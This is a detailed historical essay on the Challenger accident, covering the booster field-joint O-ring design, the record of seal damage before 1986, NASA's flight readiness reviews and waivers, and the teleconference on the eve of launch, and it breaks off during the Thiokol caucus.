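# Lessons of the Challenger disaster for safety verification before launch

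## The booster, the accident and the launch review

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart over the Atlantic on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after lifting off from Kennedy Space Center in Florida. All seven crew members died: the commander Francis Scobee, the pilot Michael Smith, the mission specialists Ellison Onizuka, Judith Resnik and Ronald McNair, the satellite engineer Gregory Jarvis, and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who planned to give lessons from orbit. The mission, designated 51-L, was the twenty-fifth flight of the shuttle, which NASA, the US space agency, had been flying since April 1981.

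In June 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers, traced the loss to hot gas leaking through a joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Engineers, statisticians and sociologists have kept returning to the case because the flight had passed every stage of NASA's careful, layered procedure for deciding whether a shuttle was fit to launch, even though several earlier flights had come back with burned seals in their booster joints.

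### The booster and its joints

A shuttle on the launch pad had three main parts. The Orbiter was the winged craft that carried the crew. The External Tank held liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen for the Orbiter's three main engines and structurally supported the assembly. A Solid Rocket Booster, a steel tube full of rubbery propellant, stood on each side of the tank. Nobody could shut a booster down once it was lit, and the crew had no survivable way to abort while the boosters were firing. Morton Thiokol, a contractor with a plant in Utah, built the booster motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the work.

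Thiokol cast the propellant in four segments and sent them to Florida by rail, lying on their sides. Crews at Kennedy stacked them upright, joining them at three "field joints" per booster, so called because workers closed them at the launch site and not in the factory. After a flight, ships recovered the empty cases, and Thiokol refurbished them for up to 20 uses.

The top rim of each lower segment formed a clevis, a steel channel with an inner and an outer leg. The bottom rim of the segment above formed a tang, a tongue that slid down into the channel, and steel pins held the two together. Two O-rings, loops of rubber just over a quarter of an inch thick, sat in grooves around the inner leg and pressed against the tang. The primary O-ring was nearer the hot gas, and the secondary was its backup. Putty filled the gap in the insulation on the propellant side to block heat.

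The joint relied on the motor's own pressure to seal it. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the putty outwards like a piston, compressing the air ahead of it. The compressed air would then force the primary O-ring across its groove and into the gap between tang and clevis. This had to happen fast, because the same pressure bent the tang and the inner leg of the clevis apart. Engineers called this bending "joint rotation", and tests had revealed it as early as 1977. In the aft joints it widened the gap by about 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary, and was essentially complete 600 milliseconds after ignition. According to the Commission, the gas pressure would ideally reach the ring 100 to 200 milliseconds after ignition, before the gap had opened far. If the pressure arrived later, the ring had to spring back into shape quickly enough to follow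 the moving metal.

Two kinds of damage showed that a seal had not worked as intended: *erosion*, in which hot gas eats into an O-ring, and *blow-by*, in which gas gets past it.

Thiokol's design also had a leak-check port, a small hole through the side of the case into the space between the two rings. After stacking a joint, technicians pumped gas into this space and checked whether the pressure held, so they did not have to pressurise the entire motor. But the test pushed the primary ring inwards, towards the propellant, so at ignition the ring had to move back across its groove before it could seal.

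### Seventy-three seconds

The joint that failed was the aft field joint, the lowest of the three on the right-hand booster. Cameras recorded a puff of grey smoke beside it 0.678 seconds after the ignition command, and eight darker puffs between 0.836 and 2.5 seconds. The darker puffs came about four times a second, close to the rate at which the vehicle was flexing after its release from the pad. The Commission inferred from the smoke's colour and thickness that grease, insulation and O-ring rubber were burning. The smoke then stopped, and NASA's analysts wrote in an appendix to the Commission's report that every system appeared to perform within its design limits until about 59 seconds.

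Nobody established what happened at the joint in that interval. A small leak may have continued out of sight of the cameras. Or aluminium oxide and other combustion debris may have plugged the gap until steering movements and high-altitude winds broke the plug. The shuttle met the first of those winds at about 37 seconds.

At 58.788 seconds a flame appeared near the joint, and within half a second it became a steady plume. The plume hit the External Tank and the lower strut between booster and tank. The tank was leaking hydrogen by 64.660 seconds. At about 72.2 seconds the strut gave way and the booster swung around its upper attachment. A second later the bottom of the hydrogen tank fell off and the booster struck the tank's upper section. Hydrogen and oxygen burned in a fireball at 46,000 feet, and aerodynamic forces tore the Orbiter apart. No alarm had sounded in the cockpit, and no flight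 controller had noticed a problem before the signal stopped.

When *Challenger* launched, the air near the pad was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier shuttle launch. For the joints, the Commission used temperatures from a thermal model of the booster's surface near the tang and clevis, and the analysts assumed that the O-rings were at the same temperature. The Commission's table of flights lists 31°F (about −1°C) for *Challenger* and 53°F (about 12°C) for the coldest earlier launch, mission 51-C in January 1985. Temperatures varied around each joint. The coldest point on the failed joint, close to where the smoke came out, was about 28°F, while the side of the booster facing the sun was near 50°F.

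Cold rubber recovers its shape slowly. According to the Commission, a compressed O-ring at 75°F is five times as responsive as one at 30°F. The failed joint was also tight, with an average gap of about 0.004 inches between its tang and clevis. This squeezed the rings so hard that they touched all three walls of their grooves, leaving no room for gas to get behind them.

After the accident, investigators reproduced these conditions in small test rigs. With the 0.004-inch gap, the ring did not seal at 25°F, was marginal at 40 and 50°F, and sealed consistently without blow-by only from 55°F. With a 0.020-inch gap, it sealed in most trials even at 25°F. The rigs kept the gap uniform around the ring, unlike a real joint, so the exact temperature thresholds are less certain than the finding that cold impaired sealing more when the gap was narrow.

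The Commission blamed the accident on a "faulty design unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors". Temperature was only one of these, along with dimensions, materials, the reuse of cases, processing and the loads on the joint. Ice may also have contributed. About seven inches of rain had fallen on the shuttle at the pad, and tests showed that frozen water could push the secondary O-ring off its seat. Other joints on the flight had similar gaps and temperatures, but it is not known whether any of them leaked.

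### Terms for evidence, and for doing without it

*Verification* means showing by test, analysis or inspection that a system meets its stated requirements. For example, a booster case had to hold the pressure of the burning motor, so technicians pressurised each segment to 112 percent of the maximum design operating pressure and then checked the steel for cracks.

*Qualification* is a broader requirement that tests show a design works across the whole range of conditions in which people may use it. Before the first shuttle flight, Thiokol fired seven full-size motors on the ground, including three designated as qualification motors, at joint temperatures from 40 to 84°F. Those firings and the later flights made up the joint's *tested range*, the conditions with known results, and 31°F was below that range.

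A *certification* is a signed statement that an item is fit for use, and is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol manager, signed one for *Challenger*'s booster motors on 9 January 1986.

NASA also graded parts by the consequences of failure. A *Criticality 1* part had no backup, and its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. A *Criticality 1R* part carried the same consequences but had a backup that would also have to fail. The field joint was initially rated 1R because it had a second O-ring. Marshall changed the rating to 1 in December 1982, after accepting that joint rotation could leave the second O-ring unable to seal.

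The Critical Items List recorded such parts. Each entry set out how the part could fail, what would follow, and why NASA was keeping it anyway. The Commission reproduced the entry for the field joint, which gave the effect of a leak as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew". The stated reasons for keeping the design included the record of a similar joint on the Air Force's Titan III rocket.

A *waiver* is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. Shuttle rules required most systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that they could have one failure and still complete the mission successfully. A joint with only one dependable seal did not meet this requirement, and NASA headquarters approved a waiver for it in March 1983.

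A *launch constraint* is a recorded problem that should block launch until someone resolves it or justifies flying with it. Marshall imposed one on the boosters in July 1985, after hot gas had passed the primary O-ring in another joint, the one at the nozzle, and eroded the secondary O-ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row and again for *Challenger*'s final flight.

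*Launch commit criteria* are the written limits that must be met for a countdown to proceed. On launch morning an inspection team compared the ice and frost on the External Tank with these criteria and found no violation, as NASA's Pre-Launch Activities Team recorded in another appendix to the Commission's report. The written temperature limit in the booster's specification applied to the propellant, whose average temperature had to be at least 40°F. The propellant cools slowly because of its large mass, and the Commission put its average temperature on launch day at 57°F, well above the limit, while the joints were at 31°F.

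### From the contractor to headquarters

The *Flight Readiness Review*, which the Commission described as a carefully planned, step-by-step activity, was meant to bring all of this evidence together. NASA numbered its management levels from the top, so the review started at Level IV and moved up to Level I.

At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing to Level III that their hardware was ready. Level III consisted of the NASA project managers at Marshall and at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Mulloy was the project manager for the boosters, and Marshall added a presentation to its own director. Level II was Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at Johnson. At this level, each part of the programme endorsed a Certification of Flight Readiness, stating that it had completed manufacture, assembly, test and checkout. Level I was a conference at the top of the agency about two weeks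 before launch. Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, chaired it, and NASA's chief engineer, the directors of the space centres and senior people from the contractors attended.

A Mission Management Team took charge 48 hours before launch and stayed responsible until the crew had left the Orbiter after landing. One day before launch, it held the "L-1" meeting to close any open work, discuss new or continuing anomalies and hear the weather forecast. Officials at Levels I and II encouraged people to report new concerns until liftoff.

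The Level I review for *Challenger* took place on 15 January 1986. The participants discussed the launch window and the flight plan. The Orbiter was too heavy for the abort landing limits, so it needed a waiver. The Commission found that the participants did not discuss the booster joints.

The L-1 meeting was on 25 January, when NASA still hoped to launch the next day. Its members reported every action closed. The one remaining issue was an approaching cold front, with rain showers and temperatures in the mid-sixties. Bad weather and then crosswinds delayed the launch to 28 January, and the forecast did not fall to the low twenties until the 27th. The managers had therefore signed off on the boosters before anyone was planning a launch in freezing weather. The Mission Management Team met again on the afternoon of the 27th and discussed how the cold would affect the pad's drains, showers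 and fire-suppression system. Nobody raised the O-rings at that meeting. Thiokol's engineers argued against the launch in a teleconference that evening. On the morning of the 28th, with the countdown holding at nine minutes, the crew and every member of the launch team gave their "go".

The review had followed NASA's directive, as both the Commission and NASA's own Pre-Launch Activities Team accepted. The team nonetheless concluded that "critical SRB [Solid Rocket Booster] flight safety issues were not addressed". A rule outside the review required project offices to report launch constraints to Level II, but Marshall had not done so. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or of the six earlier waivers.

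Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-ring damage, and that the review record would show it. The Commission found no mention of the damage for this flight in Kilminster's certificate of 9 January, the endorsement that he and Mulloy signed on 15 January, or anything else in what it called "several inches of paper". Earlier testimony and letters suggested that Thiokol's managers and Marshall's project managers believed the joint had ample margin if it passed its leak check. If they were right, there was nothing to report. But the joint was on the Critical Items List as a part whose leak could kill the crew, and the upper-level officials who signed for the flight had no documents from which to judge whether that belief was sound.

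## How seal damage came to be accepted, 1981 to 1985

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Yet before *Challenger*'s last launch, gas had heated, eroded or blown past an O-ring on 14 of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. The damage occurred in the field joints and, more often, in the nozzle joints, which connect the nozzles to the motor cases. The table is based on the Commission's account of what managers said about the damage at later readiness reviews. It lists erosion depths in inches for a primary O-ring, which was 0.280 inches thick.

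| Flight | Field joints | Nozzle joints | At Level I afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, Nov 1981 | 0.053 | none | not mentioned |
| STS-6, Apr 1983 | none | heat effects | not mentioned |
| 41-B, Feb 1984 | 0.040 | 0.039 | fly, "accepting possibility of some O-ring gas impingement" |
| 41-C, Apr 1984 | heat effects | 0.034 | not mentioned |
| 41-D, Aug 1984 | 0.028 | 0.046, blow-by | "allowable" erosion |
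| 51-C, Jan 1985 | 0.038 and 0.010, blow-by | blow-by | "acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, Apr 1985 | none | 0.068 and 0.011 | not mentioned |
| 51-B, Apr 1985 | none | 0.171 and 0.005, blow-by; 0.032 on a secondary ring | "closed" |
| 51-G, June 1985 | none | up to 0.023, blow-by | not mentioned |
| 51-F, July 1985 | none | heat effects | no nozzle damage |
| 51-I, Aug 1985 | none | 0.064 and 0.030 | "within experience base" |
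| 61-A, Oct 1985 | blow-by in two joints | 0.075 | nozzle erosion "within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, Nov 1985 | none | 0.039 and 0.017, blow-by | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C, Jan 1986 | 0.004 | 0.011, blow-by | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

### The first burned ring

After the second shuttle flight, inspectors found that gas had eroded nearly a fifth of the way through the primary O-ring in the right booster's aft field joint. The joint in the same position failed on *Challenger*, and no field joint had deeper erosion on the flights in between. Nobody mentioned the damage at any level of the next flight's readiness review. Marshall also did not give it a number in its problem-tracking system, although it numbered other flight anomalies.

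In April 1983 Thiokol reported that gas had probably come through small holes in the putty and struck the ring as a concentrated jet. Later evidence supported this explanation, but it also meant that the heat barrier in front of the rings could fail. The shuttle flew eight more times before anyone raised the second flight's erosion in a readiness review.

### A backup seal on paper

Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, had warned since the late 1970s that joint rotation could pull the metal away from the secondary O-ring. The first Critical Items List entry for the joint, in November 1980, rated it 1R but stated that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed after the motor had reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who later became shuttle programme manager, told the Commission that he would have rated a joint with that description 1.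 Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers to change the rating to 1 that December.

The Commission traced how NASA approved the new rating and the waiver it required. A Marshall board chaired by Lawrence Mulloy approved the change on 21 January 1983. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle programme manager, approved it after a telephone call with Mulloy, without convening the board that controlled programme requirements. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March, a week before the sixth flight. Aldrich and a colleague said in interviews that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied this. He testified that people in the programme had regarded the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

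Most of the managers involved continued to believe the joint had a backup. Judson Lovingood of Marshall explained their reasoning to the Commission. They thought the secondary ring would fail to seal only if the parts' dimensions added up to an unusually loose joint and the primary ring also failed after about the first 170 milliseconds, once rotation had opened the gap. Lunney, Mulloy and George Hardy, another Marshall manager, held much the same view.

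This argument had some merit, because NASA's criticality ratings always assumed the worst conditions, so a rating of 1 did not mean that the backup would usually fail. But neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver contained the managers' qualification, and Lunney admitted that he knew of no experience that showed the backup working. The analysis also considered only the dimensions of the metal parts, not how fast the rubber could follow the metal as it moved or how cold would affect that.

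Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall disagreed about how far the joint opened. In August 1985 they planned a "referee" test to settle the question, but they did not finish it before the *Challenger* accident. Meanwhile, most problem reports still labelled the field joint 1R. The Commission found that label still in Marshall's tracking system on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

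### The margin calculation

Erosion first became a formal topic at the readiness reviews after the tenth flight, 41-B, in February 1984. Thiokol filed a problem report, and at a Marshall review on 8 March its engineers argued that the damage was acceptable.

They argued that a jet of gas could erode the ring only briefly, because the gas rushed through a hole in the putty to fill the small space in front of the ring and stopped flowing once the pressure evened out. Thiokol calculated that the jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches had held 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about three times the motor's pressure. They reasoned that even the worst erosion would therefore leave enough rubber to seal the joint. Marshall concluded in its problem report that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

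The margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inches is less than 6 percent. Mulloy nevertheless described the margin to the Commission as wide, using different figures. Rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inches missing, about two and a half times the deepest erosion seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, replied that the readiness reviews had compared 0.095 with the predicted maximum of 0.090. Mulloy agreed and said that the 0.125 figure came from later tests with hot gas, although the paperwork for the sixth flight had already cited a ring that sealed with that much cut away.

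Even if one accepts 0.125, the margin over the predicted maximum is 39 percent. Mulloy's larger factor was a measure of how much worse the damage could get than any seen so far. NASA could rely on it for reassurance about the next flight only if the worst erosion so far was close to the worst possible.

Both versions of the margin also assumed that the primary ring sealed before it eroded. If the ring had not sealed, the gas flowing past it had more space to fill, so it flowed for longer and removed more rubber.

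Thiokol's case for the shuttle joint relied on the record of the Titan rocket, which had flown more than a thousand pressure joints without a failure. George Morefield, the chief engineer of United Space Boosters, knew the Titan history well. He wrote to Mulloy on 9 March that the shuttle joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's, especially as its secondary seal might not always be fully effective, and recommended a panel to reconsider the putty.

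Level I approved the next flight at the end of March. Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, ordered a formal review of the joints, but NASA classed it as outside the Flight Readiness Review, so flights did not have to wait for it. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984 and delivered its final answer in August 1985, with eight shuttle flights in between.

By September 1984 Mulloy's charts referred to "allowable" erosion. A U.S. House committee, which held its own inquiry after the accident, objected that this amounted to an allowable percentage of failure. The putty was there to keep gas away from the rings, so any erosion meant the joint was not working as designed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later used the term *normalization of deviance* for the way a group comes to accept such repeated departures from its expectations.

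### A test that damaged the joint

The putty also made the rings hard to test. The U.S. House of Representatives committee explained that the putty could hold back the gas by itself during the leak check, so a joint could pass even if its primary ring did not seal. NASA and Thiokol responded by raising the test pressure from 50 psi on the early flights to an eventual 200 psi, which was enough to blow through the putty. If a joint still held pressure, its ring must have been sealing it.

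But the check left holes in the putty. At ignition, these gave hot gas a direct path to the primary ring. Thiokol's tests in 1984 indicated that smaller holes did more damage because they produced a narrower jet. The check also pushed the ring to the wrong side of its groove, whatever the pressure. A successful check therefore showed that the ring could hold pressure from behind, but made it more likely that a jet would hit the ring from the front.

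The flight record matched this explanation. The Commission counted one damaged field joint in the first nine flights, when technicians almost always used 50 or 100 psi. After they began using 200 psi on the tenth flight, more than half of the missions had erosion or blow-by in a field joint. For the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent at 50 psi to 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi.

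These percentages do not isolate the effect of pressure. The Commission acknowledged that over the same years NASA also changed the brand of putty and the way workers laid it, stopped inspecting O-rings at Kennedy, reused more cases and brought in a new assembly contractor. Only two flights used 100 psi on the field joints. However, there was direct evidence of the mechanism before a test firing in Utah in May 1985, when observers photographed holes that the check had made and found that it had blown O-ring grease through the putty into the motor.

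People at both NASA and Thiokol knew that the check could damage the putty. John Miller, who headed Marshall's solid motor branch, called its effect on the putty an "urgent concern" in February 1984. Brian Russell, an engineering manager at Thiokol, linked the higher pressure to erosion that April. Mulloy later agreed in testimony that the check was one cause of the holes. Thiokol still recommended the higher pressure, and NASA accepted it, because both wanted to be sure that every joint had passed a real test.

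### Cold enters the analysis, then leaves it

The fifteenth flight, 51-C, took off on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, examined the boosters afterwards. In one field joint on each booster, hot gas had got past the primary ring and blackened the grease behind it. On the right-hand booster, the black grease extended 110 degrees around the joint, and heat had reached the secondary ring for the first time on any flight.

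Boisjoly regarded this as a different kind of damage from the erosion on earlier flights. A ring that had already sealed could lose some rubber to a jet of gas and stay sealed, but in 51-C's joints the gas had attacked the rings while they were still moving into place. He described this to the Commission as a race between erosion and sealing. The margin calculation could not predict whether a ring would seal before it eroded too far.

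On 31 January Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for a recap of every incident of erosion or blow-by, and Thiokol prepared its most detailed analysis so far. On 12 February Mulloy and Thiokol presented an 18-page version to the Shuttle Projects Office at Marshall. They concluded that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by", that the next flight could behave in the same way, and that the condition was acceptable. They also called the cold before 51-C the "worst case temperature change in Florida history". The rarity of such cold was a reason to expect warmer weather next time, but it did not show that the joint would work in the cold.

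By the Level I review on 21 February, a single page that did not mention temperature had replaced the 18-page analysis. It called the damage an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although the field joint had officially lacked redundancy for two years. It also cited the March 1984 review, thereby using an earlier decision to accept erosion without blow-by to help justify accepting a different kind of damage.

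In *Pre-Disaster Background*, his account of these months, Boisjoly wrote that NASA managers had insisted on softening his position on temperature for the higher reviews. The surviving charts confirm that the warning had been removed by then, but they do not show who removed it or why.

In March, Thiokol tested whether an O-ring could spring back fast enough to stay in contact with metal that was moving away. Arnold Thompson, its supervisor of structural design, had requested the test after discussing the cold with Boisjoly. As Boisjoly described it, engineers put a ring in a flight-size groove in a flat plate and squeezed it by 0.040 inches with a second plate. They brought the assembly to a set temperature, then pulled the plates 0.030 inches apart at 2 inches a minute. In flight the gap opened at about 3.2 inches a minute, so the test was somewhat easier on the ring than a launch.

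In the test, the O-ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real joint, the gap finished opening about 0.6 seconds after ignition.

The test used no gas pressure to push the ring into the gap, so it did not show that a primary ring would fail at 50°F, or even at 75°F, a temperature at which shuttles had flown safely. Engineering consultants to the U.S. House of Representatives committee had serious doubts about how the results related to rings in flight. The test was more relevant to the secondary ring, which was under no pressure until the primary failed and so had to spring back to follow the metal. Even the result at 75°F undermined the assumption that the secondary ring was a reliable backup.

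Thiokol's engineering managers considered the results too sensitive to release, according to Boisjoly, and NASA first saw them on 1 July. In August Russell sent Marshall the results and Thiokol's estimate of whether the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed. Thiokol thought it very probably would if the primary failed in the first 170 milliseconds. The chance of it holding fell between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and was small after that. A Marshall official then drafted a memo for Mulloy to send to headquarters. The memo concluded that secondary sealing in the field joint "cannot be guaranteed". The U.S. House of Representatives committee found that apparently nobody had signed or sent it.

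### The nozzle ring that never sealed

On 25 June 1985, Thiokol took apart the left nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown eight weeks earlier. The primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inches, about three fifths of its thickness, and had apparently never sealed. Gas had also eroded the secondary O-ring by 0.032 inches, but it still sealed the joint.

In February, Marshall's reviewers had seen predictions that erosion at the nozzle joint would reach at most 0.070 inches on the primary ring and 0.004 on the secondary. The actual erosion was more than twice the first figure and eight times the second. The primary ring's erosion was also deeper than the 0.125 inches at which a damaged ring had sealed in tests. The Commission calculated that if the field-joint prediction was wrong by the same factor, a primary ring there could lose 0.225 of its 0.280 inches. This was only an illustration, since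 the two joints had different geometries, but both predictions assumed that the ring would seal first.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy at a hearing that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the one for the field joint should at least be suspect. Mulloy replied that technicians had checked the 51-B nozzle at only 100 psi, so the putty could have hidden a ring that was never able to seal. The field joints already had the 200 psi check, which would have exposed such a ring. His explanation may well have been right about 51-B, but the Commission's flight table shows that the field joints on 51-C had also gone through a 200 psi check and gas had still got past their primary rings, so a ring could pass the check and then seal too late.

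Mulloy presented the nozzle problem to Level I as "closed" on 2 July, with the 200 psi check as the remedy. Nobody had told Jesse Moore, who chaired the review, about the holes in the putty, and he came away believing that higher pressure would minimise or eliminate the erosion. By then, technicians had used the check on four nozzle joints that later flew, and the Commission noted that all four had eroded.

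The same month, Mulloy and Marshall's problem assessment committee imposed the launch constraint. Marshall's written rule, from 1980, treated any open problem on a critical part as a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy described a weaker standard to the Commission. He said that at each readiness review the project had to check whether the latest damage was within its "experience base" and whether the earlier reasons for accepting it still held. This standard allowed erosion on every flight, provided it was no worse than before, and each new case of severe damage widened the experience base that the project used to judge later damage.

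Marshall recorded no similar constraint for the field joint, even though erosion there had been an open problem since 1984 and the joint had the more serious rating of the two.

### Warnings in the summer of 1985

Boisjoly thought the field joint was the greater danger because its secondary ring was a bore seal, which joint rotation could leave out of contact with the metal. The secondary ring that had saved 51-B was a face seal, a type he considered very safe. On 31 July he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of life. He asked for a full-time team to fix the joint. His manager endorsed the memo and stamped it "COMPANY PRIVATE", and Boisjoly later wrote that few people saw it until he read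 it to the Commission.

Headquarters also received warnings. Irving Davids, who managed the booster programme at headquarters, visited Marshall in July and reported twelve cases of primary-ring erosion to the Associate Administrator for Space Flight. He explained in his memo that the secondary ring in the field joint came unseated when the joint rotated, and that this had been known for "quite some time". Richard Cook, who worked on the shuttle's budget needs, wrote on 23 July that potential seal failure was compromising flight safety, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported after the accident.

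On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed headquarters on every case of erosion in the field, nozzle and igniter joints. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and urged changes to reduce rotation as soon as possible. They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if every joint passed a 200 psi leak check, was free of contamination and met the requirements for O-ring squeeze. They called for more "hot and cold" tests on small rigs, but their conclusions and recommendations did not mention the danger of a cold launch.

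The Commission judged that the briefing contained enough detail to require a fix before the next flight, which launched eight days later. The officials who heard it could have asked how a joint with a critical defect was safe to fly. But the presenters had already given an answer, and the officials did not have the cold-weather results that most directly challenged it.

### Six waivers and a mistaken closure

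Lund announced a task force on 20 August, and Thiokol soon listed 43 possible redesigns for the field joints. The team struggled to get work done. Boisjoly complained in October that six to eight people had to approve each purchase, and that the team's laboratory was still waiting for equipment it had needed since mid-September. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report that month with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues on the task force that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but he later told the Commission that he had not raised this with "the right people."

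Flights continued while the team worked. The Commission found no mention of Mulloy's six waivers in the readiness review briefings. In October, gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints on 61-A at 75°F, so blow-by could also happen in warm weather. At the Level I review in November, managers were told only about that flight's nozzle erosion. The next flight had erosion and blow-by in its nozzle joints, but Level I managers were told there had been no anomalies.

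In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Russell drafted a request to close the O-ring problems, giving 17 reasons that included tests Thiokol had not yet done. He told the Commission that engineers normally closed a problem after they had made a correction and verified that it worked. The engineers were still looking for a correction to the O-ring problems. When William Rogers, the chairman, asked why he had proposed closing them, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it."

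Thiokol asked Marshall to close the seal problem on 10 December 1985. Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor under him, testified that they had rejected the request because the problem was unresolved. But the staff who ran the tracking system recorded Thiokol's closure on 18 December, and on 23 January 1986 they added that the "problem is considered closed".

Mulloy blamed this error for the constraint's absence from *Challenger*'s readiness review. Marshall's quality staff, whose numbers had fallen as the flight rate rose, normally alerted reviewers to open problems but did not this time. The dates support only part of his explanation. The reviews for *Challenger* ran from 3 to 15 January, so the December entry might have misled the quality staff, but the final entry came after the reviews had ended. Mulloy himself knew the problem was still open, yet on 15 January he told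 Level I that the boosters had "No Major Problems or Issues".

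## The decision to launch, 27 and 28 January 1986

The argument over the O-rings began with an informal question. After crosswinds stopped the launch on 27 January, NASA's managers asked at about 1 p.m. Eastern time whether anyone objected to trying again at 9:38 the next morning. Lawrence Mulloy checked the booster equipment with written temperature limits, such as the recovery batteries, and reported no constraint. The joints had no written limit, so his check did not cover them. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor under Mulloy, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold and what it had said about cold after flight 51-C, the coldest launch so far.

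When the question reached Thiokol's plant in Utah, Robert Ebeling called a meeting of engineers at 2:30 p.m. He recalled that they were adamant in their concern about the cold, because the forecast was "way below our data base". He telephoned Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project and was in Florida for the launch. McDonald obtained a forecast of 22°F for about 6 a.m. and 26°F for launch time. He asked staff at the plant to recommend a minimum launch temperature and give their reasons, and told Ebeling that this should be an engineering decision, not a management one.

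### Two teleconferences

Two Marshall managers interpreted the first teleconference, at 5:45 p.m., differently. Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, took this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed more study. Lovingood proposed that Marshall's director, William Lucas, join the next call, and that someone warn Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at Level II. At about 6:30, Lovingood rang Reinartz to say that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Half an hour later, Reinartz told Lucas about the concern at a motel, but he did not recall suggesting that Lucas join the call. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

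The second teleconference started at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The engineers had prepared their charts in a few hours, many of them by hand, and the pages with their conclusions arrived by fax only after the discussion had begun.

Roger Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the primary O-ring because the rubber would be harder and the grease around it thicker. Thiokol trusted the secondary ring as a backup only for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, so a slow primary ring might fail too late for the secondary ring to help. As evidence, Boisjoly described the jet-black grease he had found in two joints from 51-C.

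Others on the line asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he said he could not. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past the O-rings on 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that 61-A had much less soot, and that the soot was lighter in colour.

Some test results also seemed to favour launching. In two tests at 30°F, cold gas had pressed a ring into place, but the gap in the test rig did not widen as a real joint's would. A full-size motor had also fired without blow-by at an air temperature of 36°F. McDonald objected to this comparison in testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident on 25 February. Technicians had kept that motor in a heated building until about six hours before the firing and had filled the holes in its putty by hand. Thiokol calculated that the motor's O-rings had been at about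 47°F.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, their temperature on flight 51-C. The predicted O-ring temperature for the next morning was 29°F.

Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who normally certified the motors, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy challenged their conclusion. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not recommend launching if Thiokol objected. That would have stopped the launch if the meeting had ended then, but at about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes so that Thiokol's staff could talk among themselves.

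### The caucus

Just before Thiokol left the line to caucus, McDonald said, as he remembered it, that cold was bad for both O-rings but worse for the primary, because the leak check had pushed the primary to the wrong side of its groove and the secondary to the right side. He wanted Thiokol to consider this when choosing a minimum temperature. Mulloy and Hardy took the remark as an argument for launching. Jerald Mason, who ran Thiokol's Utah operations, said it was the main reason for the caucus. McDonald told the Commission he would be surprised if anyone had taken it as support for a launch.

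The caucus lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly testified that Mason opened it by saying a management decision was necessary. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural design, walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again. He stopped when he saw he was not persuading them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from 51-C and 61-A, and also gave up.

Mason told the Commission that two considerations had changed the managers' minds. First, O-rings with 0.125 inches cut out of them had sealed in tests, and this was about three times the erosion on 51-C. Second, if a cold primary ring let gas past, the gas would immediately push the secondary ring into its sealing position, before the joint had opened far. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, asked how Mason knew that erosion would not be three times as deep on another flight. Mason replied that this was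 "the judgment issue that we finally got down to".

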